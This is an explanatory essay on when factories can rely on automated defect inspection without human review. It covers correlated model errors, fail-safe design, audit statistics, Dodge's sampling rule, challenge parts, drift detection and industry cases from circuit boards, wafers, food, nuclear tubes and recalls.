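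In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. More than one program failed on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three deciding by majority vote failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

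Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. Errors in training labels can similarly cause inspection models to share failures. If inspectors labelled hairline cracks as good, two models trained on those labels will both learn to accept the cracks.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. The caliper factory would have a similar problem at much higher failure rates. By the zero-miss formula, demonstrating a joint miss rate of 0.04% would take about 7,500 defective calipers, which the factory would need more than ten years to produce.

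It is more realistic to aim for a second check that matches the reviewer. If the check catches all nine of a sample of nine defects that the first machine missed, we can be 95% confident that it catches at least 70% of such defects. The nine should differ in type and origin. Collecting them would still take 450 days if the first machine misses one defective caliper every 50 days.

### Shared errors between AI models

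*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) measured how often image classifiers trained on the same photographs made errors together. Two convolutional networks, a common type of vision model, made strongly correlated errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model. The models were small and not tuned for accuracy. The result is a reason to choose a second model of a different type, but it doesn't show how much that would help on a production line.

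The two most accurate models may not make the best pair. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate language models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Models from the same company or with the same architecture also agreed more often on wrong answers. Vision models may or may not follow this pattern.

Running the same model again adds very little. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six vision-language models three times each on following paths in pictures. Each model's runs largely agreed on which pictures it got right, scoring between 0.64 and 0.96 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two runs were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 to 74% of the time.

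*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a more extreme result, though its AI agents were not inspecting images. Two agents using the same model both failed on 36.3% of missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6%. These figures imply that at least 90% of each agent's failures were shared. Some of the overlap may have occurred because one agent passed its work to the other.

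Different models can also make the same mistake. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) includes pictures on which three separately trained vision-language models confidently gave the same wrong answer while largely ignoring the image. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

People's errors may overlap less with a machine's than a second machine's would. *LAION-C* (2025) reports agreement of only 0.15 to 0.45 between the errors of people and vision models, on the same type of scale. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that people's errors on distorted pictures resemble other people's errors more than almost any model's. Neither study used factory images, but a plant that replaces its reviewer with a second model may lose a check that makes mistakes on different items, even if the model is more accurate overall.

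### Making the second check different

The table lists five kinds of second check, roughly from least to most independent of a first model that reads a camera image. It does not rank them by how many defects they find.

| Second check | Defects that can still get past both |
|---|---|
| Another model on the same image | Anything the image doesn't show, or that shared training labels call good |
| Another camera or lighting | Defects below the surface or under dirt |
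| Another physical method | Flaws too small for either method |
| Functional or leak test | Flaws the camera misses that do not yet affect function |
| Process data | Flaws the camera misses that arise while the process looks normal |

Bosch's needle station uses the second approach, photographing each needle from 18 angles. But the same model examines every picture of the seat, so it could miss an unfamiliar kind of damage in all of them.

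A second test that uses a different physical method shares fewer causes of error with the first. X-rays show how much metal lies along the beam, so they reveal pores well but can miss a thin crack that lies across the beam. Ultrasound reflects strongly from such a crack. Nuclear plants combine methods to inspect the tubes of steam generators, where heat from reactor water makes steam for the turbine. EPRI's *Pressurized Water Reactor Steam Generator Examination Guidelines* (2006), from the power industry's research institute, treat ultrasound as an occasional addition to the routine test, which uses electric currents.

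Plants can also pressure-test installed tubes, which EPRI's *Steam Generator In Situ Pressure Test Guidelines* (2012) describe as a direct way to evaluate the tubes' strength and leakage. Such a test does not depend on anyone recognising a flaw in a signal.

Process data record how a part was made instead of how it looks. If a foundry logs that the metal was too cold, it can hold every caliper from that pour, even if all of them look good. Butt and colleagues' model used process data to predict faults on the simulated soldering line. Such data are best at finding problems that affect a whole batch, and they don't show handling damage such as a scratch from a forklift.

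### Two analyses of the same tube

Steam-generator inspection is another example of software serving as the second analyst. This is in-service inspection, which checks the generator's tubes for damage from operation. A probe travels through each tube and induces eddy currents in the thin metal wall. Cracks and worn spots disturb the currents, and an analyst looks for the resulting changes in the signal.

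The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reproduced the usual procedure in an exercise with eleven teams. Each team had a primary, a secondary and a resolution analyst, who reported independently. In a 1996 inspection procedure, the NRC told its inspectors to check whether plants required two independent analyses.

Software then took over much of the second analysis. Zetec's *Take Control of Your Future* (2016), a booklet from a vendor of such software, cites a survey in which more than 95% of nuclear plants used automated analysis for the secondary inspection. Zetec also expected more plants to automate the primary analysis, or to use a single automated pass with no second analysis.

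According to the foreword to the NRC's 2016 study *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data*, plants sometimes used software in place of human analysts, which may make it harder to detect new kinds of degradation or other problems, such as tube supports that have moved. The study tested a widely used program on a mock-up with hundreds of flaws. A low voltage threshold caused a false call near a tube support, while a higher threshold caused the program to miss flaws near supports.

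At a later meeting with the NRC, industry representatives argued that automated analysis cannot become complacent. They said plants can test it by moving or removing supports in the data and by inserting artificial flaw signals anywhere in a tube. Such tests address the NRC's concern about unusual conditions, but only for the conditions someone thought to include.

Some pairs of automated analyses are more independent than others. Quality Magazine's *Advancing NDT Analysis* describes processing one set of data with two different software configurations, or using a probe with two different coils and analysing each coil's signal separately. Two coils provide more independence than two configurations reading one signal, but calling them completely independent, as the magazine does, is too strong. Both coils travel on the same probe, so a probe that moves too fast or wobbles could spoil both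 signals.

Outsiders cannot readily check from public documents whether two automated analyses are enough under the current US guidelines, or how different the two must be. Industry representatives told the NRC that EPRI's examination guidelines contain the performance requirements for automated analysis. The public draft from 2006 has separate headings for independent analysis teams, automated analysis and resolution, but omits the rules beneath them. The newest edition, Revision 9, dates from 2025. Cothron (2025), a program manager at EPRI, sent it to the NRC and asked the agency to withhold it from the public.

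Vendors offer full automation. Framatome's *AIDA Integrated Data Analysis Platform* (2025) can analyse eddy-current data automatically or with an analyst. In Europe, ENIQ distinguishes four roles for machine learning, including full automation and an independent second analysis. It considers the independent second analysis the most conservative use.

### When no verdict arrives

Sometimes a check produces no usable result because a cable comes loose, a lamp fails or the model takes too long. What happens to the part then depends on the machinery. If an air jet removes rejected parts, a computer crash lets every part through because the jet doesn't fire. If a gate opens only on an accept signal, the same crash causes every part to be rejected. The second design is fail-safe, meaning a fault leads to the safer outcome.

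Knight and Leveson describe two older examples. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control its signals, which turned red if the programs' outputs differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Disconnecting it was safe because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it. A factory has an easier choice, since it can usually reject the part or stop the line.

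Several faults can look like an acceptance unless engineers plan for them:

| Fault | Why a defective part could pass | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing picture | The software counts only bad pictures | Reject unless every picture is present |
| Dark or blurred picture | The model finds no visible defect | Check picture quality before inspecting |
| Frozen camera | An old picture of a good part arrives again | Match each picture to its part and time |
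| Late answer | The part has already left the station | Keep the gate closed until the answer arrives |
| Second check offline | It never rejects anything | Require an accept signal from both checks |

Bosch's rule rejects a needle with three bad shaft pictures, for instance, so a bad needle with six pictures missing might have only two bad ones left and pass. EPRI's specification for a similar problem in tube inspection calls for a data quality check during the inspection, so that the plant can retest tubes whose data are unacceptable.

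A second check that fails unnoticed can undo much of the benefit of redundancy. If two independent checks each miss 2% of defects, but one is offline 5% of the time while the line keeps running, the joint miss rate rises from 0.04% to about 0.14%. Challenge parts can reveal that a check has stopped working, but the failure is obvious immediately if the check must actively accept every part.

Rejecting everything during a fault is safe but can become expensive. If both factories run around the clock, a ten-minute fault affects about 700 caps, worth $14 in total, or 14 calipers, worth $840 in total. The caliper line should stop after a few parts without an inspection result, and the plant should keep those parts apart from ordinary rejects. After repairing the fault, the plant can inspect them again because they have not yet had a valid inspection.

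## How are errors found once nobody checks accepted parts?

A loose cable or a crashed computer is easy to notice, but there is no sign of trouble when a machine accepts a cracked caliper with high confidence. The caliper goes into a box with the good ones and nobody determines its true condition, so the plant can't count its escapes (defective parts that pass inspection).

Suppose the caliper plant examines only the rejects. Over 50 days it confirms 99 defective calipers, all of which the machine rejected, so the detection rate appears to be 100%. If a lamp then dims and the machine catches only half of the defects, the plant confirms 50 over the next 50 days, and the detection rate still appears to be 100%. The plant sees only that there are fewer confirmed defects, which looks like better casting.

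Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It occurs, for instance, when doctors take biopsies only from patients whose scans look suspicious, and so never learn how many tumours the scans missed. Machine-learning researchers use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. A bank, for example, never finds out whether the loan applicants it turned down would have repaid.

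The bias can also spoil retraining. If engineers add accepted parts to the training data as examples of good ones, the new model learns to accept the kinds of defects the old model missed.

### What a random audit can find

A plant can correct the bias by examining a random sample of accepted parts and weighting the results. If the cap factory audits 1% of accepted caps, each escape it finds represents about 100. Over 60 days it should find about three, which gives an estimate of 300 escapes. The machine rejects 29,700 defective caps in that time, so its estimated miss rate is 300 out of 30,000, or 1%.

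Auditing finds errors slowly when escapes are rare. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one escape, the auditor has to check a number of parts equal to about three divided by the escape rate.

| | Bottle caps | Brake calipers |
|---|---|---|
| Escape rate | 50 ppm | 10 ppm |
| Accepted parts to check | about 60,000 | about 300,000 |
| Time needed if 1% are audited | about 60 days | about 60 years, at 250 working days a year |
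| Time needed if every part is checked | about 14 hours | about 150 days |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every defect. An auditor who misses 30% of them needs 86 days for the caps, and 214 days for the calipers even when checking every one. Auditors also fail good parts by mistake. If they fail one good cap in 1,000, they will report about 60 good caps along with the three real escapes, so someone has to confirm each finding.

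Finding a few escapes still doesn't give a precise rate. Three escapes among 60,000 caps are compatible with a true rate of about 10 to 146 ppm. Auditing 1% of the calipers for a year covers about 5,000 and will probably find no escapes, which would show only that the rate is likely to be below 600 ppm. Random audits can't confirm a rate of 10 ppm within any period useful to the plant.

Audits are better at revealing large failures. If a damaged mould leaves a notch that the machine can't detect in 400 of a day's caps, that day's audit has about a 98% chance of including at least one. The caliper plant is worse off because it audits only 20 parts a day. If 1% of its calipers suddenly start passing inspection with defects, the audit takes five days on average to find one, and by then about 100 defective calipers have left the station.

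An audit can find more escapes with the same effort if it concentrates on parts that scored close to the reject threshold. Suppose half of the escaped caps are among the 1% of accepted caps with the highest scores. Checking all of those would find 2.5 escapes a day, against one every 20 days for a random audit of the same size. But this audit would miss the other half, including new kinds of defect that the machine scores far from the threshold. The plant needs some random checks as well, and it must record each part's chance of selection so that it can weight the results correctly.

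### Dodge's rule for withdrawing and restoring review

In 1943, Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published a rule for deciding when to check every part and when to check only a sample. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) explains that he designed it for "belt" production, where parts arrive one after another instead of in lots. The rule has two steps:

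1. Check every part until $i$ parts in a row are good.
2. Then check only a fraction $f$ of the parts. As soon as one is defective, go back to step 1.

Applied to automated inspection, the checkers are human reviewers and the parts are those the machine has accepted. Let $q$ again be the machine's escape rate. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the average length of each step. Step 1 lasts $(1-(1-q)^i)/(q(1-q)^i)$ parts and step 2 lasts $1/(fq)$ parts. Reviewers check everything in the first step and a fraction $f$ in the second, so over a long period the share of parts they check is

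$$F = \frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-q)^i}$$

Defective parts get through only among the parts nobody checks. The escape rate after review, which Dodge called the average outgoing quality, is therefore

$$q\,(1-F) = \frac{q\,(1-f)(1-q)^i}{f+(1-f)(1-q)^i}$$

Suppose the caliper plant requires 2,000 good calipers in a row, which is one day's production, and then checks one in 50.

| Machine's escape rate | Share of accepted calipers checked | Escape rate after review |
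|---|---|---|
| 10 ppm | 2.0% | 9.8 ppm |
| 100 ppm | 2.4% | 98 ppm |
| 1,600 ppm | 33% | about 1,070 ppm |
| 5,000 ppm | 99.8% | 11 ppm |

While the machine works as expected, the rule costs about $80 a day in reviewers' time and stops almost no defects. If the machine gets much worse, the rule brings back full review, and very few defects get through. The long-run escape rate is highest, at about 1,070 ppm, when the machine gets only moderately worse, because it then lets through many defects but still produces enough clean runs to end full review. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. It is about a hundred times the caliper plant's normal escape rate, so the rule protects against a serious failure of the machine but can't guarantee 10 ppm.

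The formula assumes that reviewers find every defect in the parts they check and replace each defective part with a good one. Mikami (1956) notes in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* that the rule applies only to checks that don't destroy the part. The process must also be in statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant probability of a defect and independence between parts. A broken lamp or a cracked mould violates both conditions.

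Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that there is still a limit without statistical control, but a different one. Hryniewicz gives it as

$$\frac{1/f-1}{1/f+i}$$

For the calipers, this limit is 49 out of 2,050, or 2.4%, more than 20 times the other limit. It assumes an "evil demon" who sends only good parts while reviewers check everything and only bad parts while they sample. Hryniewicz considers a sudden jump from an acceptable to an unacceptable defect rate much more realistic.

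If reviewers check one caliper in 50, an average of 49 defective calipers pass before they check the first bad one, whether the defects come in a burst or over several months. If reviewers miss 30% of the defects they check, an average of about 70 pass before they catch one. The long-run escape rate does not show this delay. At 10 ppm, a single period of sampling would last ten years on average, and the plant would probably have replaced the machine by then.

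Dodge therefore suggested choosing $f$ by how quickly the plant needs to notice a problem. Suppose the caliper plant wants at most a 5% chance that a whole day passes without an alarm when 1% of its calipers are defective but accepted. It would have to check about 15% of all its calipers, or 300 a day, which takes almost 17 hours of work.

Later versions of Dodge's rule change what happens after the first defect. Hryniewicz calls the immediate return to full checking the rule's weakest point, because frequent switching is hard to organise. One variant keeps sampling unless a second defect turns up soon after the first. Another also checks the next four parts straight away, in case quality has suddenly deteriorated. These changes make sense for cheap products with occasional random defects, but if a caliper is supposed to have ten escapes per million, even one defect in a sample of 40 a day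 is strong evidence that something has changed.

How the plant picks its sample also matters. If a mould makes 50 caps at a time and the caps stay in order, checking every hundredth cap means always checking the same position in the mould. Picking one cap at random from each hundred avoids this.

### Challenge parts and the last good check

A plant can send a part with a known defect, called a challenge part, down the line and learn within hours whether the machine still catches that defect. Steel tube makers have long checked their ultrasonic testing equipment this way. They cut notches of a known size into a reference tube and run it through the equipment at regular intervals.

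ISO's *Non-destructive testing of steel tubes* (2010) requires an equipment check at least every four hours, at the start and end of a production run, and whenever the operator changes. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Ultrasonic Testing of Metal Pipe and Tubing* (2022) sets the same four-hour limit. If a check fails, the manufacturer must readjust the equipment and re-examine all tubing tested since the last acceptable check, because the equipment may already have been faulty when it accepted those tubes.

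The interval between checks therefore sets the largest number of parts that a failure can affect. If both factories run around the clock, four hours' production is about 16,700 caps or 333 calipers. Scrapping the caps costs about $330. The calipers are worth $20,000, so the plant would rather inspect them again, either by running them through the repaired machine or by having people spend about 18 hours reviewing them. Running challenge parts every hour would reduce the number of calipers to reinspect to 83.

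The plant can only re-inspect parts it still has. A caliper factory can keep each batch on site until the next check succeeds, so that a failed check leads to extra work instead of a recall. This requires a few hours of storage, but it makes the re-inspection rule much more useful.

A successful check is weaker evidence than a failed one, because the machine may catch the defect in the challenge part and still miss smaller ones. ISO warns that the reference notch isn't the smallest flaw that the equipment can detect. Similarly, a trained model that rejects a caliper with a 5 mm crack may no longer detect 2 mm cracks. The plant should include defects close to the limit in its checks and record the machine's score each time. If a challenge part that normally scores 0.70 drops to 0.55 against a threshold of 0.50, the machine still rejects it, but the margin has fallen from 0.20 to 0.05.

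The check should also cover the whole station. ASTM requires manufacturers to run reference tubes under conditions that simulate production, and a factory can do the same by sending the challenge part past the camera at full speed and checking that it lands in the reject bin. As with the qualification images, engineers should keep pictures of the challenge parts out of the training data.

### Drift

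Challenge parts test whether the machine catches defects the plant already knows about. To notice other changes, the plant can monitor the machine's ordinary output. ENIQ recommends watching the false reject rate closely, because performance usually deteriorates when the data differ from a model's training data, and false rejects are likely to increase first. Good parts are far more common than defective ones, so there are many more opportunities for a false reject than for a miss.

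The caliper plant has about ten false rejects a day. If the daily number varies only by chance, it will reach 20 about once in 290 days, so a day with 20 is a good reason to check the camera. If the miss rate also doubled, it would add only one escape in 50 days, too few to notice in any daily figure.

This requires someone to keep examining rejects, or at least a sample of them. Otherwise the plant can't tell whether the machine is rejecting more good calipers or the foundry is making more bad ones.

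A drop in false rejects can also be a warning. Dimmer light may lower every part's defect score, so that the machine rejects fewer good parts and fewer defective ones. Production managers should therefore treat a welcome drop in scrap as a possible inspection failure. If a plant expects ten false rejects a day, five on a single day is hard to distinguish from chance, but 25 over five days is well outside the normal range.

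Scores from accepted parts can reveal such a shift sooner, since the machine produces about 2,000 of them a day. The plant can also track the brightness and sharpness of the pictures. It should base its alarm limits on several months of normal variation between shifts, suppliers and seasons, or ordinary changes such as sunlight through a window will set off alarms.

These figures may all stay the same when a new defect appears that the model classifies as normal, such as a missing bolt hole. Process data, such as the load on the drill, are more likely to reveal the defect.

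### Bringing review back

A factory should decide in advance which signals will trigger a return to human review, because a manager with a late delivery has an incentive to dismiss the first one as a coincidence.

| Signal | Caliper plant | Cap factory |
|---|---|---|
| A challenge part passes | Stop, repair, re-inspect back to the last good check | Stop, repair, scrap or re-run the caps |
| An audit finds one escape | Review every accepted caliper until the cause is known | Record it and continue |
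| An audit finds two escapes in one day | Hold shipments and search the stock | Hold the day's caps and look for the cause |
| False rejects leave their normal range | Run extra challenge parts and review accepted calipers | Run extra challenge parts |
| The product, camera or software changes | Review accepted calipers until new tests succeed | Repeat the tests |

The cap factory should expect its audit to find an escape every 20 days, so a single one means little. Two on the same day would happen by chance about once in 800 days. *MIL-STD-1916* requires military suppliers to act on even a single critical defect, notify the government's representative and keep records of the corrective action.

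Restoring human review of all 2,000 calipers a day, at 200 seconds each, requires about 14 inspectors working eight-hour shifts. A plant that let its inspectors go two years ago probably can't find 14 competent ones overnight, and would have to stop the line. Regular audits help keep a few people in practice.

Changes are the only trigger for new checks that the plant can schedule. ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* calls for performance to be rechecked after maintenance, software upgrades or changes to the manufacturing process, and possibly for full requalification after a large change. It also suggests running a reference part at the start and end of each shift to catch deterioration in the X-ray detector.

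The plant can test new software on its original qualification images. Testing a new lamp or lens requires new pictures of the same parts, so the plant needs to have kept the parts themselves.

ENIQ describes a way to keep improving a model without changing the one that makes the decisions. The qualified model stays frozen while a copy learns from new inspection data. The copy's results play no role in inspections until it has also been qualified. This also gives engineers time to notice if the new data contain defects that the old model accepted.

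### Escapes that reached customers

Without these checks, the plant learns from its customers about defective parts that passed inspection. In early 2025, Hyundai's routine monitoring of warranty claims found complaints about rear-view cameras that didn't work. Hyundai's laboratory examined 21 of the cameras between March and June and found cracked solder in some, according to AutoInformed. The manufacturer issued its final report in late September, and a recall followed.

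Warranty claims work best for defects that a driver notices quickly. If one escaped caliper in 20 has a flaw that affects braking, as assumed earlier, the caliper plant would ship one such caliper every four years. Even if its escape rate rose tenfold, it would ship one about every five months, and each might take years to fail.

Delays of this length are common. In 2023, Toyota recalled cars built between July 2020 and April 2021. About 0.2% of the recalled seat sensors may have had a cracked capacitor, according to Toyota's filing with the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-865*). Noticing a defect early doesn't always shorten the delay. In December 2020, Honda's plant in Alabama found one faulty brake booster assembly, and the supplier, Veoneer, began marking both nuts on every assembly to confirm that they were there. But Veoneer only decided to report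 a potential safety risk in May 2023, according to the report to NHTSA.

The best-documented failure of an automatic reject system involved the airbag manufacturer Takata. Its presses formed explosive propellant into tablets, and an "auto-reject" function monitored the pressing force and removed tablets that had not been compressed enough. According to *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a US Senate Commerce Committee staff report, a machine operator at Takata's plant in Moses Lake, Washington, had turned the function off, so some poorly compressed tablets may have gone into airbags between April 2000 and September 2002. Such propellant could deteriorate and burn too fast, bursting the metal inflator.

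Takata learned in early 2013 that a press had stopped rejecting tablets made with too little force, more than ten years after the last of those tablets was made. The reject function compared a measured force with a limit and used no trained model, but a camera station could fail the same way if someone disabled its reject gate. A simulated low-force reading at the start of each shift would have revealed the fault.

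The disabled function explains only a small part of the Takata disaster. NHTSA attributes the recalls, which cover about 67 million inflators in the United States, to a design defect in the propellant system. Pouliott (2023), in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, reports that by January 2023 ruptured Takata inflators had killed 24 people and injured more than 400 in the United States.

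Gaps in Takata's records made the recalls larger. In 2011, Honda could not account for about 2,400 replacement inflators, and had to recall 833,277 vehicles, nearly 350 for each missing inflator, to be sure of reaching every car that might contain one. In 2014, Takata found that it could not always tell which batch of propellant had gone into which inflator, and six carmakers expanded their recalls or began new ones.

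Good records can keep a recall small. In December 2025, Motorcar Parts of America recalled replacement brake calipers for a Ford van chassis because they could fracture. *Brake caliper may fracture* (2025) lists 440 calipers and advises owners not to drive the vehicles until they are repaired. The company knew on which dates its supplier had assembled the housings incorrectly, so it could limit the recall to calipers from two production periods of two days each (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E081*, 2025).

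## Where does inspection already run without human review?

Evidence on how often factories inspect successfully without human review comes mainly from the companies themselves, which report saved labour far more often than missed defects. Recalls show only what can happen when inspection fails.

### Circuit boards

On a typical circuit-board line, people review only the boards that the optical inspection machine rejects, and most of those boards are good. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) describes a line where an operator looks at every pin the machine marks as defective. If the operator agrees with the machine, a second operator examines the pin under a microscope and may still find it good.

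Siemens' factory in Rastatt, Germany, makes controls for heating systems, including oil and gas burners. Siemens' *Using AOI false call reduction software increases first pass yield* reports that the inspection machines on the factory's four lines passed only 60% of boards, and that 97.5% of the rejected boards were false calls, meaning they had no real defect. The plant added a model that uses the machine's measurements to decide whether a rejected board is a false call before an operator has to check it. The model learned from operators' past verdicts.

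Siemens says this raised the share of boards that pass first time by 42%. That must mean from 60% to about 85%, because a rise of 42 percentage points would take it above 100%.

| Per 1,000 boards | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass without an operator | 600 | about 850 |
| Go to an operator | 400 | about 150 |
| False calls among those | 390 | about 140 |
| Defective boards among those | 10 | 10, if the model releases none |

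Siemens gives no escape rate, so the last figure is uncertain. Siemens says it addresses concerns about escapes in an assessment stage and requires each model to be at least as accurate as the baseline. The accuracy requirement is weak, because a model that released every rejected board would be right 97.5% of the time. The model would add 100 escapes per million boards if it released 1% of the defective boards, and 1,000 if it released 10%.

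The operators may have become more reliable. Tobias Morlock, who runs process and technology at the plant, says the constant false calls caused "alarm fatigue" and made operators more likely to approve a faulty board. About 1 in 15 of the boards they see is now defective, compared with 1 in 40 before. However, Siemens both runs the factory and sells the software, and it gives no figures to support its statement that the model is consistently more accurate than the operators.

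A study by Pfab and Rothering, two Siemens researchers, shows how such a filter can fail. They split a chronological set of inspection records in half, trained models on most of the first half, and tested them on a random fifth of it. On average, two models met both of the study's targets, including the 1% limit on released defects. The researchers then applied these two models to the second half, in five consecutive periods, to simulate use in a factory. Depending on the period, one model released 5 to 9% of the real defects and the other released 10 to 15%.

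Both models still cleared roughly 40 to 78% of the false calls. A manager who tracked only the operators' workload would have considered the filter a success, and without checks on the released boards, no record would have shown otherwise.

The random test did not reveal the problem because its boards came from the same period as the training data. Some groups of similar records appeared only at certain times, so later boards differed from the ones the models had learned from. A plant should therefore train a filter on older boards, fix the threshold, and then test the filter on its most recent boards. Nearly all the models in the study could have met both targets if the researchers had picked the threshold after seeing the right answers, which a factory can't do.

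A filter's test scores can also make it seem better than it is. Krishnaraj and Chopade cite a semiconductor inspection system by Haddad and colleagues in which 98.2% of the units accepted at the last stage were good. The other 1.8%, or 18,000 parts per million, were defective. The rate could be lower in normal production, since test sets often contain a larger share of defects.

Other board factories report savings too, but the figures come from vendors. AWS's *Siemens Electronics Factory Erlangen Reduces Machine Learning Deployment Time by 80%* (2024) reports that another Siemens plant more than halved its false call rate. The plant can now retrain a model and put it into use in about five minutes, down from 30, but that leaves no time to collect new test evidence.

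At Siemens' plant in Amberg, a model replaces some machine tests rather than human inspections. X-ray inspection at the end of the line had become a bottleneck, and another X-ray machine would have cost about €500,000. According to Siemens' *Digital transformation*, the model uses process data to predict whether a board's solder joints are sound, and therefore whether it needs an X-ray. Siemens reports overall factory quality of 99.9990%, or 10 defects per million, but doesn't give a separate figure for boards that skip the test.

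### Semiconductor wafers

Chip factories take far more pictures than people could look at. In *Deployment of convolutional neural network solutions for image computing*, Le Gratiet, Le Cunff and colleagues (2022) explain that a factory produces millions of images a year. Measuring and inspection tools process most of them directly, and people look only if a tool raises an alarm. The team wanted neural networks to examine all the images, including those no person would otherwise see.

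Where people did review images, they often disagreed. Semiconductor Engineering's *Fabs Drive Deeper Into Machine Learning* cites a 2007 paper that found 43% agreement among experienced operators, although operators repeated their own verdicts 93% of the time. In 2018, Intel reported that people took six to nine months to learn to classify defects with 90% accuracy, and that their accuracy then typically fell to between 70 and 85% (Tuv, Guven and colleagues, in *Faster, More Accurate Defect Classification*). A model can outperform these reviewers without being especially good, though it may copy mistakes in the labels it learned from.

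Intel's model classifies a defect only when it reaches a set level of certainty. Operators classify the rest, and engineers use their answers to retrain the model. If one layer of a chip keeps having defects, an engineer can raise the required certainty for that layer, which sends more of its images to people without switching the system off. Tuv and colleagues report that the system classifies most wafers with the required accuracy, but don't say what that accuracy is.

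These classifications help engineers trace defects to the machine or process that caused them. A wrong label can delay a repair, but it doesn't directly cause a bad chip to ship.

Western Digital came closer to automating the accept-or-reject decision. At its site in the Philippines, people used to work around the clock judging electron-microscope images of samples from incoming wafers. If the samples passed, the wafer could go into production. Constantino and Gonzales (2025) report in *CDSEM Automated Inspection and Defects Classification Using a Multiclass Deep Learning Approach* that a model now classifies the images, and that this has cut the workforce needed for inspection by as much as 50%.

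Each defect type has its own threshold, based on how critical users consider it. Images that fit no known class go into an "unknown" group for future training. The system alerts staff to hold or release wafers, but fully automating the final decision is still only a recommendation. Constantino and Gonzales say defect detection improved, but give no error rates from before or after the change.

Intel has also replaced some microscope inspection in the process that grinds wafers thinner and covers the back with a protective film. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Smart Manufacturing Using Computer Vision and AI for Inline Inspection* that inspectors used to check only a certain percentage of wafers, after both steps were finished. By the time they inspected one lot, up to nine more might have gone through the same faulty tool. The film could also hide damage from the grinding.

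Four cameras now photograph Intel's wafers during grinding, and a model can sound an alarm or stop the grinding tool. In a nine-month trial at two factories, Intel found that this system could catch up to 50% of problems earlier. The company expects to avoid up to $2 million of scrap a year. Inspectors had checked only a sample of the wafers, so the model didn't have to match a person who looked at every one.

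Jia and colleagues don't report how many defects the system misses. They give its detection range as 6 to 12 micrometres, but mention that a grinding defect may be only 5 micrometres long. Intel also retrains the model every quarter, so evidence from the trial may not apply to the version in use today.

Other large chipmakers describe similar changes. Micron says its technicians and engineers no longer need to classify wafer defects by hand. TSMC's *Machine Learning for Quality Management* describes a system for its chip-packaging plants that handles more than a million images a day and can hold back entire lots. Both companies are describing their own systems, and labour savings and image counts don't measure what share of defects those systems miss.

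### Food and packaging

Food sorting often runs without human review. A tonne of rice contains roughly 40 million grains, so a machine that sorts a tonne an hour must inspect about 11,000 grains a second. It uses air jets to blow discoloured grains and stones out of the stream. A person can check samples of the sorted rice, but not the machine's individual decisions. The pharmaceutical vial line is slower, but still too fast for a person to keep up with.

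A mill can check a sorting machine by measuring how many discoloured grains remain in the sorted rice and how much good rice the machine throws away. A comparison with human inspectors would mean little at these speeds. The manufacturer's performance figures are only a starting point, because sorting machines behave differently with each crop and setting.

An inspection mistake may let through a dark grain of rice, which is only a blemish, or a piece of glass in a jar, which can injure someone. Food companies call a step a critical control point if it is essential to keeping such a hazard out of the product. In *Trust, but verify*, Muriki, a food safety and quality manager, argues that an AI system that does the job of a critical control point needs the same validation.

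Metal detectors in food plants are a useful precedent because nobody opens the packets they accept, even though a piece of metal could hurt a customer. Plants rely on a simple physical signal and regular challenge tests. They commonly run small pieces of metal through the detector and check that the line rejects each one.

### Steel tubes and cast wheels

Steel tubes can carry high-pressure steam or gas, and a broken wheel can cause a crash. If plants can accept tubes or wheels without anyone reviewing the inspection result, safety-relevant parts don't always need human review.

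Tube mills were using automatic acceptance before deep learning became common in factories. In ultrasonic testing, the equipment compares the echoes from each tube with an alarm level, which operators set using a notch of known size. Under ISO's standard for steel tubes, a tube passes if its signals stay below that level. If they reach it, the mill treats the tube as suspect and can retest it, repair it, cut off the bad section or reject it. People set up the equipment and deal with suspect tubes, but the standard doesn't require them to re-examine the ones that pass.

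Several features of tube testing make this possible. A tube has the same cross-section along its whole length, and the equipment keeps the probe in a fixed position relative to it. The test covers a narrow range of flaws, and operators can use the notch as a physical reference for the alarm level. Regular checks with notched tubes limit how many tubes a fault can affect. Customers can also order a water-pressure test, which may reveal a leak that the ultrasound missed.

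The standard is good evidence that the industry accepts this arrangement, but it does not show how many flawed tubes get through. To show that, a mill would need to publish results from an independent test.

Castings are harder to judge automatically because their shapes are more complicated and some flaws are acceptable. *Automated Defect Detection through Flaw Grading in Non-Destructive Testing Digital X-ray Radiography* (Hena, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) covers aluminium die castings. Qualified inspectors normally compare the X-ray images with ASTM's reference pictures, which show flaws such as pores and shrinkage at increasing levels of severity. They then decide whether a part's flaws are bad enough to reject it. The paper cites a study that found human interpretation about 80% effective.

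Hena and colleagues developed software that grades flaws detected by another program, then accepts or rejects the part. It can apply a customer's criteria instead of ASTM's. The team tested the software on flaws taken from real images and arranged artificially, so the study shows how a plant could automate the decision, but not that any plant has done so safely.

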